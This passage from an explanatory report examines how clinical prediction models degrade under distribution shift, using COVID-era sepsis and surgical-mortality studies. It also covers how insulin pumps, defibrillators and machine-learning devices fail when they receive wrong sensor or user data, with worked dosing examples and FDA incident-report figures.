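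Strictly speaking, the second hospital's monitors produce erroneous inputs rather than a distribution shift, but the two problems can look identical in a database. Staff can distinguish between them by measuring the same patients with both hospitals' monitors.

Butler and colleagues propose that developers draw a causal graph before choosing a remedy. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value would change how likely each value of B is. A square stands for the setting, such as a hospital or a period, and an arrow from the square points to whatever differs between settings. For example, the arrow points to the blood pressure reading if the monitors differ, or to the patients' illness if the patients differ.

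A graph can also reveal an unreliable input before release. Butler and colleagues give another example, a model that uses a biomarker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms, to predict severe dementia within two years. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, and others at the first signs. A model trained at the first kind of clinic learns to associate a prescription with imminent severe dementia, so it will overestimate the risk at the second kind. The researchers would leave the prescription out, even though this may lower accuracy at the original clinic.

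The third example concerns readmission for heart failure. A specialized hospital admits only people who are seriously ill with heart failure, severe asthma or both. Its patients without asthma tend to have worse heart failure, because heart failure alone had to be serious enough to justify admitting them. A model trained there therefore associates asthma with a lower risk of readmission. This spurious association is weaker at a community hospital with looser admission rules, so the model's predictions are less accurate there. Weighting is a suitable remedy in this case, but it requires data on people the first hospital did not admit.

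These cases show how the reasoning works, but they do not test whether models designed this way fail less often. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs are often incomplete or wrong. Whoever draws one must also foresee the change, which is hardest for a rare event.

### Why testing misses rare events

Suppose an event occurs on average once in 10,000 patient-days, independently for each patient. The chance of seeing it at least once in n patient-days is

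1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once, n must be about 30,000. A hospital ward with 100 occupied beds would take 300 days to collect that much data. In general, the number needed is roughly three divided by the event's probability.

The main trial of the Omnipod 5 insulin pump followed 240 people for about three months, or roughly 21,600 person-days. A trial of that size has about a 12% chance of missing an event of this frequency, and about an 81% chance of missing one ten times rarer.

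Testing a model on a single rare event does not show how well it handles events of that kind. Testers would need about 300,000 patient-days to collect 30 such events. They would also have to analyze the events separately, because a model that was wrong in every one of them would lose only 0.01 percentage points of overall accuracy.

This calculation assumes that events affect patients independently. A pandemic affects nearly everyone at once, so the number of years in the data matters more than the number of patients. If a comparable event happens once in 50 years, a six-year dataset has about an 11% chance of including one, even if it covers a million people. Holding back some cases for testing does not help, because they come from the same six years.

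### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers measure how a rare event affects models already in use at hospitals. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in four US health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned each hospital's data on the date of its first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

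| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share reached 23% a week later. It generally rose at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

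These figures do not prove that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer of the healthier patients, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues accept that this can explain the larger share of patients with alerts.

The fall in patient numbers could explain only part of the rise. If all the missing patients had been too healthy to trigger an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, raising the share from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from about 410 additional alerts a day.

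Those additional alerts may still have been correct. Wong and colleagues cite a finding that more than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so even a perfectly accurate warning system would probably have raised more alerts. Checking this would require knowing what share of the alerted patients had sepsis before and during the first wave, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

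Many alerts were probably false from the start. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent evaluation in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its positive results were correct.

The study is therefore good evidence that the workload rose, but only weak evidence that the model failed. The workload was a problem in itself, because staff had to respond to 43% more alerts during an emergency. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had built many of their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could lead to the wrong response in a patient with COVID-19.

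### Surgical risk models in Munich

Better evidence of lost accuracy comes from a university hospital in Munich, because researchers there knew which patients had died. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict death in hospital after non-cardiac surgery, using only information available before the operation. The training data came from a pool of 107,468 patients treated between June 2014 and March 2020. The study was retrospective, so no clinician acted on the predictions.

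The researchers used two measures, the AUC (which they call AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. The AUPR summarizes precision over all levels of recall. A model that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the death rate, which was about 1% here.

When deaths are this rare, the AUPR can halve while the AUROC hardly changes. If 100 of 10,000 patients die, a model that flags 70 of the deaths and 5% of the survivors raises 495 false alarms, and 12% of its flags are correct. If it flags 10% of the survivors instead, it raises 990 false alarms, and only 7% of its flags are correct. The AUROC is based on the share of survivors flagged, which has risen by only five percentage points.

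The table gives the results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees. The model was trained only on pre-pandemic data.

| Test period | Deaths in the test group | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014–March 2020 | about 177 | 0.951 | 0.144 |
| April–May 2020 (first wave) | 22 | 0.914 | 0.074 |
| June–September 2020 | 61 | 0.931 | 0.150 |
| October 2020–May 2021 | 125 | 0.944 | 0.177 |
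| June–October 2021 | 65 | 0.944 | 0.118 |

The AUROC of a neural network trained on the same data fell from 0.942 to 0.914, and its AUPR fell from 0.187 to 0.074. During the first wave, the proportion of emergency admissions rose from 18.0% to 22.8%, and the patients were older and sicker. The death rate barely changed, from 0.8% to 1.0%, so label shift is unlikely to be the main cause.

Only 22 patients died in the first wave, so chance could have changed these results considerably. The uncertainty range for the first-wave AUROC, 0.871–0.957, includes the earlier value. The published range for the AUPR, 0.064–0.086, is probably too narrow, because the AUPR depends mainly on where the model ranked those 22 patients. But the AUPR was between 0.118 and 0.177 in all the other periods, so chance alone is a less convincing explanation.

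The old model's results recovered without retraining as surgery returned to normal, so what it had learned was still useful. Andonov and colleagues therefore warn against retraining too early on data from a temporary disruption.

Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, tested whether the choice of model mattered. They used AutoML, software that builds and tunes many models automatically, to train 269 models of several types on 102,666 cases from 2014–2019. The models had an average AUROC of 0.92 and an average AUPR of 0.22 on patients from January to March 2020, compared with 0.87 and 0.07 on patients from the first wave. Averaged over the models, AUROC fell by 5.5% and AUPR by 69%. The death rate was 1.0% in both groups.

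They then tried three simple ways to make the models more robust: giving older data less weight, training only on the last six months of 2019, and putting all numerical inputs on a common scale. None prevented the decline. This is consistent with a sudden change, because even the most recent training data came from before it.

The large number of models makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Both studies come from the same hospital and appear to use the same 2,251 first-wave patients, so all 269 models depend on the same 22 deaths. The fall in AUPR is also measured from an unusually high starting point. The models averaged 0.22 in early 2020 but only 0.12 on held-out data from 2014–2019. Measured from 0.12, the fall would be about 40%.

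Kagerbauer and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to covariate shift, because the distributions of many inputs had changed. They also see signs of concept shift. Their best neural network before the pandemic relied mostly on codes for the type of surgery, while the one that did best during the first wave relied more on laboratory values and the number of specialist consultations. They warn that using such a model in practice could have sent more patients to closely monitored beds when those beds were scarce.

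### What later studies found

Later research supports the view that disruptions can degrade models, but the effects vary considerably. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* reports that data can shift during a pandemic as well as at its start. A model that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients did worse when researchers trained it on data up to October and tested it on data from November and December than when they drew the training and test data at random from all the months.

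The largest of the later studies, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), followed a model in actual use, the Care Assessment Needs score of the US Veterans Health Administration. The score estimates the risk that a veteran will be hospitalized or die within 90 days, and covers more than 5 million people. It is a logistic regression, a simple kind of model that adds up weighted inputs, much like the invented lactate score.

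The share of high-risk veterans who were later hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% for the December 2016 scores to 14.3% for the December 2020 scores. Among all veterans, the share fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that there were about 18,300 additional false positives over this period.

That fall in prevalence explains nearly all of the lost precision. The study counted the top 10% of scores as high risk, so the number of flagged veterans stayed almost the same while there were fewer outcomes to find. The model flagged about 48% of the veterans with an outcome in both years. With that figure held constant, the expected precision is

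0.48 × 3.8% / 10% ≈ 18% in the first year, and 0.48 × 3.0% / 10% ≈ 14% in the last

The effect was therefore close to that of a pure label shift, even though the distributions of 19 inputs, such as office visits and telehealth use, had also changed markedly. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs they suspected, the decline was no smaller, as one would expect if the inputs were not the main problem.

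The pandemic may not be the main cause either. The outcome rate was 3.9% in the 90 days to March 2019 and 3.1% in the 90 days to March 2020, a period that fell mostly before the pandemic disrupted US hospitals. By March 2021 it was only slightly lower, at 3.0%. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018, and 2019 with 2020, so neither of their two shorter comparisons covers the largest single change, between the 2018 and 2019 scores.

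In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death within two weeks. They simulated its use on past data. Their statistical test found no shift in the data for the pandemic period as a whole, but found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. As in Munich, the disruption was short, and an average over many months could hide it.

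### Shortages, outages and new equipment

A hospital that runs short of a laboratory test has to ration it, which changes what a missing result means. Prasad and colleagues warn that a sepsis model may treat a missing result as reassuring, and that this is more dangerous during a shortage.

Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that clinicians normally order a lactate test for 98 of them and for half of the other 900. Of the 452 untested patients, only 2 have sepsis, or 0.4%. A shortage then prevents half of the tests, regardless of how ill the patients are. The untested group now contains 51 patients with sepsis and 675 without, so 7% have sepsis. Every recorded value is still correct, but a model that treats a missing test as a sign that sepsis is unlikely would falsely reassure clinicians about 51 patients with sepsis instead of 2.

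Subasri and colleagues measured a similar effect at one hospital, where the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, changed in 2015 and 2018. Both changes lowered the model's performance in some groups of patients. Among people with respiratory disease, for example, the AUROC fell by 0.12 and the AUPR by 0.26.

These results show that a change in testing habits can harm a model, but Subasri and colleagues do not attribute the changes to a shortage. Their margins of error come from training the model five times with different random starting values, so they do not measure how much the results for a small group of patients might vary by chance.

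A computer outage or a cyberattack that takes records offline could have a similar effect. Staff may switch to paper, so results reach the model late or not at all, and the software may fill the gaps with old or normal values. If the outage affects only the laboratory system, the model may keep producing scores from vital signs alone, with no on-screen warning that data are missing. These effects are predictions based on how models handle missing data, and the amount of harm would depend on the model and the length of the outage.

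New equipment does not always cause a shift in the data. When two of the Toronto hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a more sensitive one in 2015, Subasri and colleagues detected no shift. This may be because their model had 91 inputs, so changing one had little influence.

In other cases, better equipment changes what a diagnosis means. Butler and colleagues describe the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in cancer care, in which a more sensitive scan leads doctors to reclassify patients into a different disease stage, though their health hasn't changed. Suppose 100 patients are diagnosed with early-stage cancer. Of these, 80 have a 90% chance of survival, and the other 20 have undetected spread and a 60% chance, so the group's average is 84%. Another 100 patients have late-stage cancer and a 30% chance. A new scanner detects the spread in the 20 patients, and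 doctors move them to the late-stage group. Average survival rises to 90% for the early stage and 35% for the late stage, though no patient's outlook has improved. A model that learned survival by stage from the old scans will now underestimate survival in both groups.

New definitions can have the same effect as new equipment. Doctors once defined sepsis mainly by signs of inflammation, but the Sepsis-3 criteria of 2016 define it by organ dysfunction. A model trained on the older diagnoses still predicts sepsis as it was previously defined. If a hospital checks the model's alerts against the new criteria, some will count as false even though the model, the patients and their measurements have not changed.

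## Why can an insulin pump that acts on wrong data cause severe harm?

Most of the hospital models described so far produced a score or an alert, which a clinician could ignore. An automated insulin delivery (AID) system responds to a false reading by delivering insulin under the skin, often without anyone's approval. Nobody can remove that insulin, and it keeps lowering glucose for several hours. At night the wearer may sleep through the first symptoms of low glucose.

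The controller also uses later readings from the same sensor to assess each dose, so a failed sensor can make an overdose look like too little insulin. This applies to both hand-designed and learned controllers.

### A sensor stuck at 200

Suppose a sleeping person's glucose is 120 mg/dL, but the sensor is stuck at 200. The pump's target is 110, and the correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin. The person has not eaten, and steady basal insulin alone would keep glucose at 120. The numbers are invented, and the controller is a simple hand-designed rule that isn't taken from any product.

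A full correction would be

(200 − 110) / 50 = 1.8 units

This dose lowers glucose by 1.8 × 50 = 90 mg/dL. It would bring the person to the target if their glucose were 200. Because their glucose is actually 120, the dose lowers it toward 30, which is dangerously low.

A more cautious controller might give only 60% of the correction, or 1.08 units, which leads toward 66. But an hour later the sensor still reads 200. By then 0.8 units of the first dose are still "on board": insulin on board is insulin already delivered that has not yet finished acting. The controller subtracts it from the full correction and gives 60% of the rest:

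0.6 × (1.8 − 0.8) = 0.6 units

The total is now 1.68 units, which would lower glucose toward 36. The table continues the example for another hour, assuming that one unit of insulin is on board by then.

| Time | True glucose (mg/dL) | On board before dose (units) | New dose (units) | Total given (units) | Glucose is heading toward (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 66 |
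| 1 hour | 106 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.68 | 36 |
| 2 hours | 86 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 2.16 | 12 |

True glucose is still a normal 86 mg/dL when the controller gives the third dose, so the wearer probably has no symptoms. Most of the harm comes later, because 1.48 units of insulin have not yet acted.

Subtracting insulin on board slows the overdose. A controller that ignored it would give 1.08 units every hour and reach a total of 2.16 units after one hour instead of two. The subtraction also keeps active insulin from exceeding the full correction of 1.8 units. But as earlier doses wear off, the controller gives new ones, so the total delivered keeps growing while the sensor is stuck.

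Glucose would probably not fall to 12. The liver releases some glucose, and a person who wakes up can eat sugar. Real controllers also dose every few minutes, adjust basal insulin and may limit the total insulin dose.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*, tested a predictive controller on 100 simulated patients, with sensor and pump errors and large amounts of carbohydrate. The simulated patients were at high risk of hypoglycemia. When the researchers added a calculation of insulin on board and a setting that adapts how strongly the controller reacts, the risk became low and glucose stayed in the target range 86% of the time. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much the calculation of insulin on board contributed.

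Researchers have also tested false readings on people, under supervision in a clinic. They replaced the sensor readings of an experimental closed-loop system with blood glucose measurements that were either left correct or scaled to be 20% too low or 33% too high. Participants skipped their insulin before breakfast. Overnight, the controller kept the value it received near its target of 120 mg/dL in all three conditions, so true glucose was about 90 mg/dL when the readings were 33% too high. Of the six participants with falsely high readings, four needed extra carbohydrate after breakfast to prevent hypoglycemia, and one needed it during the night. The value the controller received stayed in the safe range every time, so a home trial that judged safety by the sensor alone could have missed the problem.

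### A false low reading

Now suppose true glucose is 150 mg/dL and the sensor falsely reads 60, so the controller suspends insulin. If basal insulin normally runs at 0.8 units an hour, a two-hour suspension withholds 1.6 units. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, glucose ends up about 80 mg/dL higher than it would have been, at 230. That is too high, but one episode is unlikely to be dangerous, and the controller can give more insulin once the sensor recovers.

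Short suspensions of insulin delivery usually have modest effects. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* describes 52 automatic suspensions in 10 adults, which lasted 41 minutes on average. In the 35 that lasted at least 20 minutes and had a clear turning point, glucose rose by about 23 mg/dL. Forecast lows triggered these suspensions, not known sensor faults, but the missing insulin should have a similar effect. The review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* found reports of only mild rebound highs and minimal ketones (the acids that build up in ketoacidosis) after temporary suspensions.

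A false low that lasts or keeps returning is more serious. Without insulin, the body breaks down fat and releases ketones faster than it can clear them. Pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, so the wearer has no long-acting insulin in the body. The false low also hides the true rise in glucose, so the high-glucose alarm does not sound. According to the review *Severe Hypoglycemia*, the MiniMed 640G, an older pump that can suspend insulin but is not fully automated, resumes basal insulin after at most two hours if the user does nothing. This limit protects against one long false low, but repeated false lows could still cause the pump to withhold a lot of insulin.

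Too much insulin normally causes harm faster than too little. In the example of the sensor stuck at 200, true glucose would probably fall below 70 during the third hour. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* warns that hypoglycemia may lead to seizures when sensor readings stay low for two to four hours. It adds that people with type 1 diabetes have weaker defenses against low glucose at night, and that an unconscious person cannot respond to an alarm. Ketoacidosis usually takes longer, though in a pump user it can begin within several hours. Its early signs, such as thirst and nausea, give a person who is awake some time to test for ketones and inject insulin.

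### Where wrong readings come from

A typical CGM has a small enzyme-coated electrode under the skin. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* explains that the enzyme reacts with glucose to generate a current proportional to the local glucose level, and a calibration converts the current into an estimate of blood glucose. Errors can arise in the tissue, the chemical reaction or the calibration.

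Pressure on the sensor is a common cause of false lows at night. When someone sleeps on the sensor, the reading can drop while blood glucose stays the same. Bequette (2014), in *Fault Detection and Safety in Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas Systems*, lists this and dropout among the main anomalies of CGM signals.

Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, describes a 10-year-old who used the CamAPS FX controller. Pressure on the sensor repeatedly produced low readings, the system cut or suspended insulin, and glucose then rose too high. Caregivers had to act on 12 of 14 nights and gave 18 manual correction doses during the two weeks. After a correction, they often watched the child for another 90–120 minutes because automatic delivery had resumed and the combined insulin could cause a true low. This is weak evidence for how often the cycle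 occurs, because it concerns one child and Altnickel reports no blood tests to confirm which low readings were false.

Some drugs interfere with the sensor's chemical reaction. Hydroxyurea, for example, causes false highs that can vary over the day. *Real-World Accuracy of a Continuous Glucose Monitoring System after Radiologic Exposure* used only readings taken between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because its patients typically took the drug in the morning. A sensor that agrees with a finger-stick test at bedtime may therefore be wrong by noon the next day. Oxygen can also affect glucose readings. Huang, Demirel and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of the Dexcom G6 Continuous Glucose Monitor During Hyperbaric Oxygen Exposure*, note that blood glucose meters based on the enzyme glucose oxidase read falsely low at high oxygen pressure, as in the chambers used to treat some diabetic ulcers.

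A calibration error affects every reading that follows. Suppose a wearer with fruit juice on one finger calibrates the sensor with a blood test that shows 160 mg/dL when the true value is 120. Later readings may then be about a third too high, much like those in the clinic experiment. In *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy* (2017), Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton simulated 30 days of pump treatment with models of 43 commercial meters. A meter's constant bias changed both the number of severe hypoglycemia events and long-term average glucose. Sensors are also least accurate on the first day after insertion, according to *Sensor Life and Overnight Closed Loop* (Tauschmann, Allen and colleagues, 2016).

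Regular finger-stick tests can expose a sensor bias, but not immediately. Under the protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, participants were to test before breakfast and the evening meal, and to recalibrate if the sensor read more than 3.0 mmol/L (54 mg/dL) too high. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, an error just under that limit could lead to about one unit of unnecessary insulin. An error that began after the evening test could go undetected until morning.

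A lost signal is safer than a false one in that the software can detect the gap. In the same protocol, the pump returned to a preset insulin rate within 30 minutes of losing the signal. However, insulin already delivered would keep acting, and the preset rate might not suit the person's needs at that moment.

### Wrong entries by the user

A user can also give the controller wrong data by entering the wrong amount of carbohydrate. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people overestimated 49% of meals containing less than 30 grams and underestimated 64% of meals containing 60 grams or more. Overestimating a small meal is the more immediate danger because it can cause the pump to deliver too much insulin.

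Suppose a person needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and enters 45 grams for a meal that contains 25. The pump gives two units too many, enough to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL. The sensor is correct, so the controller can respond to the fall by suspending basal insulin. But if the basal rate is 0.8 units an hour, suspending it for two hours withholds only 1.6 units, and much of that reduction comes after the meal dose has begun to act.

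Manual insulin doses appear to be an important cause of severe hypoglycemia in practice. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* followed more than 8,600 CamAPS FX users over more than 500,000 days of closed-loop use. Of the 11 severe events reported, seven seemed related to users giving themselves too much insulin. This does not rule out sensor errors in those cases, since a false high reading can also lead a user to take an extra dose.

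### Correct readings from a changed body

Even with a correct glucose reading, the controller's assumptions about insulin can be wrong. An infection or steroid treatment usually makes the body less sensitive to insulin, and exercise usually makes it more sensitive, sometimes until the next morning. This is a form of concept shift, because the same glucose level and dose now lead to a different result.

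The table shows what the 1.8-unit correction does to a person whose glucose really is 200 mg/dL. The correction factors are invented, but the directions of change are realistic.

| Condition | Fall per unit (mg/dL) | Glucose after 1.8 units (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 50 | 110 |
| Infection or steroid treatment | 30 | 146 |
| After long exercise | 75 | 65 |

During an infection, an accurate sensor lets the controller correct part of the error by detecting that glucose is still high and adding insulin, although dose limits may prevent it from adding enough. When a steroid course ends, a controller that has adapted to high insulin needs may give too much until it adapts again.

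After exercise, the controller may not detect the effect until glucose is already falling. One possible remedy is to give it other data. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a randomized trial by Jacobs and colleagues of a model-predictive controller that used heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch. As a separate safety function, a neural network suspended insulin when it forecast low glucose. The comparison system had the same safety function but asked the user to confirm exercise before it reduced insulin by preset rules.

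During a 12-hour session in the clinic, participants spent 1.3% of the time below 70 mg/dL with the fully automatic system and 2.5% with the other system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But average glucose in the two hours after exercise was lower with the automatic system, at about 131 mg/dL compared with 144. Both systems responded to exercise, so the trial does not measure the harm from a controller that ignores it.

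A failed infusion set, the tubing and small catheter that carry insulin from the pump into the skin, causes a different mismatch. The catheter may come loose, insulin may leak, or fatty lumps may form at the site, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*. The CGM correctly shows rising glucose and the controller orders more insulin, but little or none reaches the body. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* reports that many of these faults do not trigger the pump's pressure alarm.

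The fault also corrupts the calculation of insulin on board, because the controller counts insulin that never entered the body. The insulin history is therefore an erroneous input, even though the glucose reading is correct. The controller may then hold back doses that the user needs, even after the user has replaced the set. The CamAPS FX users had 13 reported cases of ketoacidosis. Four were related to infusion set failure, and closed-loop control was not running during six.

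### The benefits and the remaining risk

These dangers need weighing against the risks of manual dosing, which also depends on imperfect readings and human judgment. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 adults used a model-predictive AID system for 12 days and a pump with a CGM but without full automation for another 12. With AID, their typical time in range (70 to 180 mg/dL) rose from 61% to 69%, and time below 70 fell from 3.5% to 1.6%, or by about 27 minutes a day.

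*Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 randomized trials with about 900 participants. Automated insulin delivery increased the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range by 11.5 percentage points, or nearly three hours a day. The gain was 8.5 points during the day and 19.7 at night, when a sensor fault is also hardest to notice.

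Time in range is calculated from CGM readings, so sensor error could distort it. But AID also lowered HbA1c, a laboratory measure of average glucose over the previous two to three months, by 0.41 percentage points. Because HbA1c is measured without the CGM, this result makes it much less likely that sensor error explains the improvement.

The trial results are less certain for rare, severe events. Four trials that reported rates of severe hypoglycemia gave a risk ratio of 1.70 for automated insulin delivery (AID) compared with other treatment, with an uncertainty range of 0.63 to 4.60, so the true effect could be a reduction or a large increase in risk.

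Seven cases of ketoacidosis occurred with automated insulin delivery (AID) and one in the control groups. Steiman de Visser and colleagues calculated a ratio of 2.24, with a range of 1.13 to 4.42, although their summary says that AID did not increase adverse events. The range is probably too narrow, because one more case in the control groups would have doubled their count, but the imbalance is still a reason for caution.

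Ketoacidosis during automated insulin delivery (AID) may come more from the pump hardware than from the algorithm. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, reports that trial investigators consistently attributed ketoacidosis to infusion set failure or to people not using the device as instructed. In some of the trials that Steiman de Visser and colleagues combined, the control group included people who injected their insulin. Injections have no infusion set to fail, so comparing them with AID cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of wearing a pump.

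A larger study found a similar pattern. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, by Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, compared hybrid closed-loop with open-loop treatment in people aged 2–20 with type 1 diabetes. It included nearly 14,000 participants, according to the German Center for Diabetes Research's *Comparison of Hybrid Closed Loop and Open Loop Systems*. Hypoglycemic coma was less common with closed-loop treatment, but ketoacidosis was more common, especially in patients with high HbA1c. The overall rate of severe hypoglycemia did not differ, according to HealthDay's *Study Explores Effect of Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy on Diabetic Complications* (2025). Patients were not assigned to treatments at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of these results.

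The absolute risks seem to be low. CamAPS FX users reported fewer than one case each of severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis per 100 years of closed-loop use, although they may not have reported every event. On this evidence, automated insulin delivery (AID) improves glucose control for most people and lowers the risk of some severe lows, but ketoacidosis remains a concern. The totals do not show how many severe events began with a false reading.

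### Trials of learned controllers

Researchers at the University of Virginia have tested a controller in which a neural network calculates the insulin dose. Its developer, Boris Kovatchev, called this the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas, according to the UVA School of Medicine. Rodrigues and colleagues report that each of the 15 adults in the trial spent one 20-hour hotel session using the network and another using an established model-predictive controller.

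The network had learned to imitate that older controller from about 4.5 million simulated days of its operation. Participants' glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the older controller, and below 70 mg/dL about 2% of the time with both. When both programs received identical inputs, their doses differed by an average of only 0.031 units an hour.

The network probably imitates the original controller this closely on many faulty readings too. If the controller would give 1.08 units because of a false reading of 200, an accurate copy should give about the same dose. The network's response is harder to predict when a fault produces a pattern missing from the simulated data it was trained on.

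Rodrigues and colleagues also describe AIDANET, a smaller neural network that six adults used at home for a week while staff monitored them remotely. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its small doses differed from those of the original algorithm by less than 0.032 units, and there were no differences when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. These results support the claim that AIDANET copies the original algorithm accurately in ordinary use, but six people would be unlikely to encounter a rare sensor fault in one week. Rodrigues and colleagues mention no experiment with deliberately false readings in their accounts of the seven trials in the review.

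Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues observed a learned model misinterpreting correct data. Their neural network used two hours of glucose and insulin data to detect meals that the user had not announced, and a model-predictive controller handled the rest of the dosing. In 13 adults, the network detected 20 of 24 meals, on average about 26 minutes after they began, and made four false detections.

One false detection occurred after a participant ate sugar to treat low glucose. The participant's glucose rose quickly, as it would after a meal, and the network classified the rise as a meal. In the paper's example, a detected meal of 30 grams leads to a recommended dose of 2.25 units. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, that dose could lower glucose by about 112 mg/dL in someone who has just recovered from a low. The trial participant's calculated risk of low glucose stayed below the researchers'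 threshold for concern. Participants also had to confirm each meal dose, and they or the study staff could change it, so the trial did not test the network dosing for meals on its own.

The system returned to background (basal) insulin if communication with the sensor or pump failed. This fallback protects against missing data, but a plausible false reading would not trigger it. The researchers planned to turn off meal detection after the user reported eating rescue carbohydrates. That protection would depend on the user remembering to report them while recovering from hypoglycemia.

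### An implanted defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator also acts on its own readings. It measures the heart's electrical signals through a wire called a lead and gives a shock when it detects a dangerously fast rhythm. A damaged lead can produce electrical noise that resembles such a rhythm, and the device may then shock a conscious person whose heart is beating normally. If the noise continues after the shock, the device may detect the false rhythm again and give another shock. These devices have traditionally used hand-designed rules, such as limits on heart rate, so this error can occur without a learned model.

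An insulin controller has much more time to check its data than a defibrillator does. Some fast heart rhythms kill within minutes, so a defibrillator cannot wait for the patient or a doctor to approve a shock, whereas an insulin controller can usually wait for another reading before it corrects high glucose. A mistaken shock is painful and can occasionally disturb the heart's rhythm, but it lasts only a fraction of a second. The effects of a mistaken insulin dose may not be felt for an hour or more, and sugar can still counteract the dose in that time if somebody notices the mistake.

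## What do incident reports and recalls show?

The evidence on insulin pumps so far comes mostly from calculations, simulations and supervised trials, which are usually too small to reveal a rare fault. Incident reports and recalls can reveal faults that occur in daily use. Manufacturers, hospitals and patients report injuries and malfunctions to FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers also issue recalls, which may remove a device from use or correct it while it stays with its owner, for example through a software update.

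Both kinds of record contain many examples of devices that received bad data or none. They contain much less about learned models.

### 266 reports on machine-learning devices

David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and other researchers at Macquarie University in Australia analyzed 266 MAUDE reports from January 2015 to October 2021, involving 25 machine-learning devices. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes the study as the first of its kind.

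The reports were hard to find because FDA did not record whether a device used machine learning. The researchers took 508 device names from published lists and searched MAUDE for each one. For every device with a report, they read FDA documents and marketing material to confirm that it used machine learning. They left out devices that only supply data to another product's model, including continuous glucose monitors (CGMs). Their counts therefore exclude false CGM readings, the main source of error in the insulin pump examples.

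Two researchers independently classified each report, and a third helped settle disagreements. The table shows the main categories.

| Where the problem arose | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| The device failed to capture data | 203 | 76% |
| The device captured wrong or damaged data | 15 | 6% |
| The device's algorithm or other software went wrong | 28 | 11% |
| The user chose wrong settings, entered wrong data or positioned the patient wrongly | 11 | 4% |
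| The user relied on the device for something it was not intended to do | 7 | 3% |

The first two rows add up to 82%, the share of reports that involved data acquisition. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure in an argument about attackers who feed false data to a device.

The figure is easy to misread because most of these reports describe mechanical breakdowns, such as parts that moved unexpectedly, overheated or broke off. A machine that stops halfway through a scan usually gives its algorithm nothing to analyze, so the algorithm produces no result rather than a wrong one. One model of mammography machine also accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. Of the other 82, at least 34 (41%) involved data acquisition.

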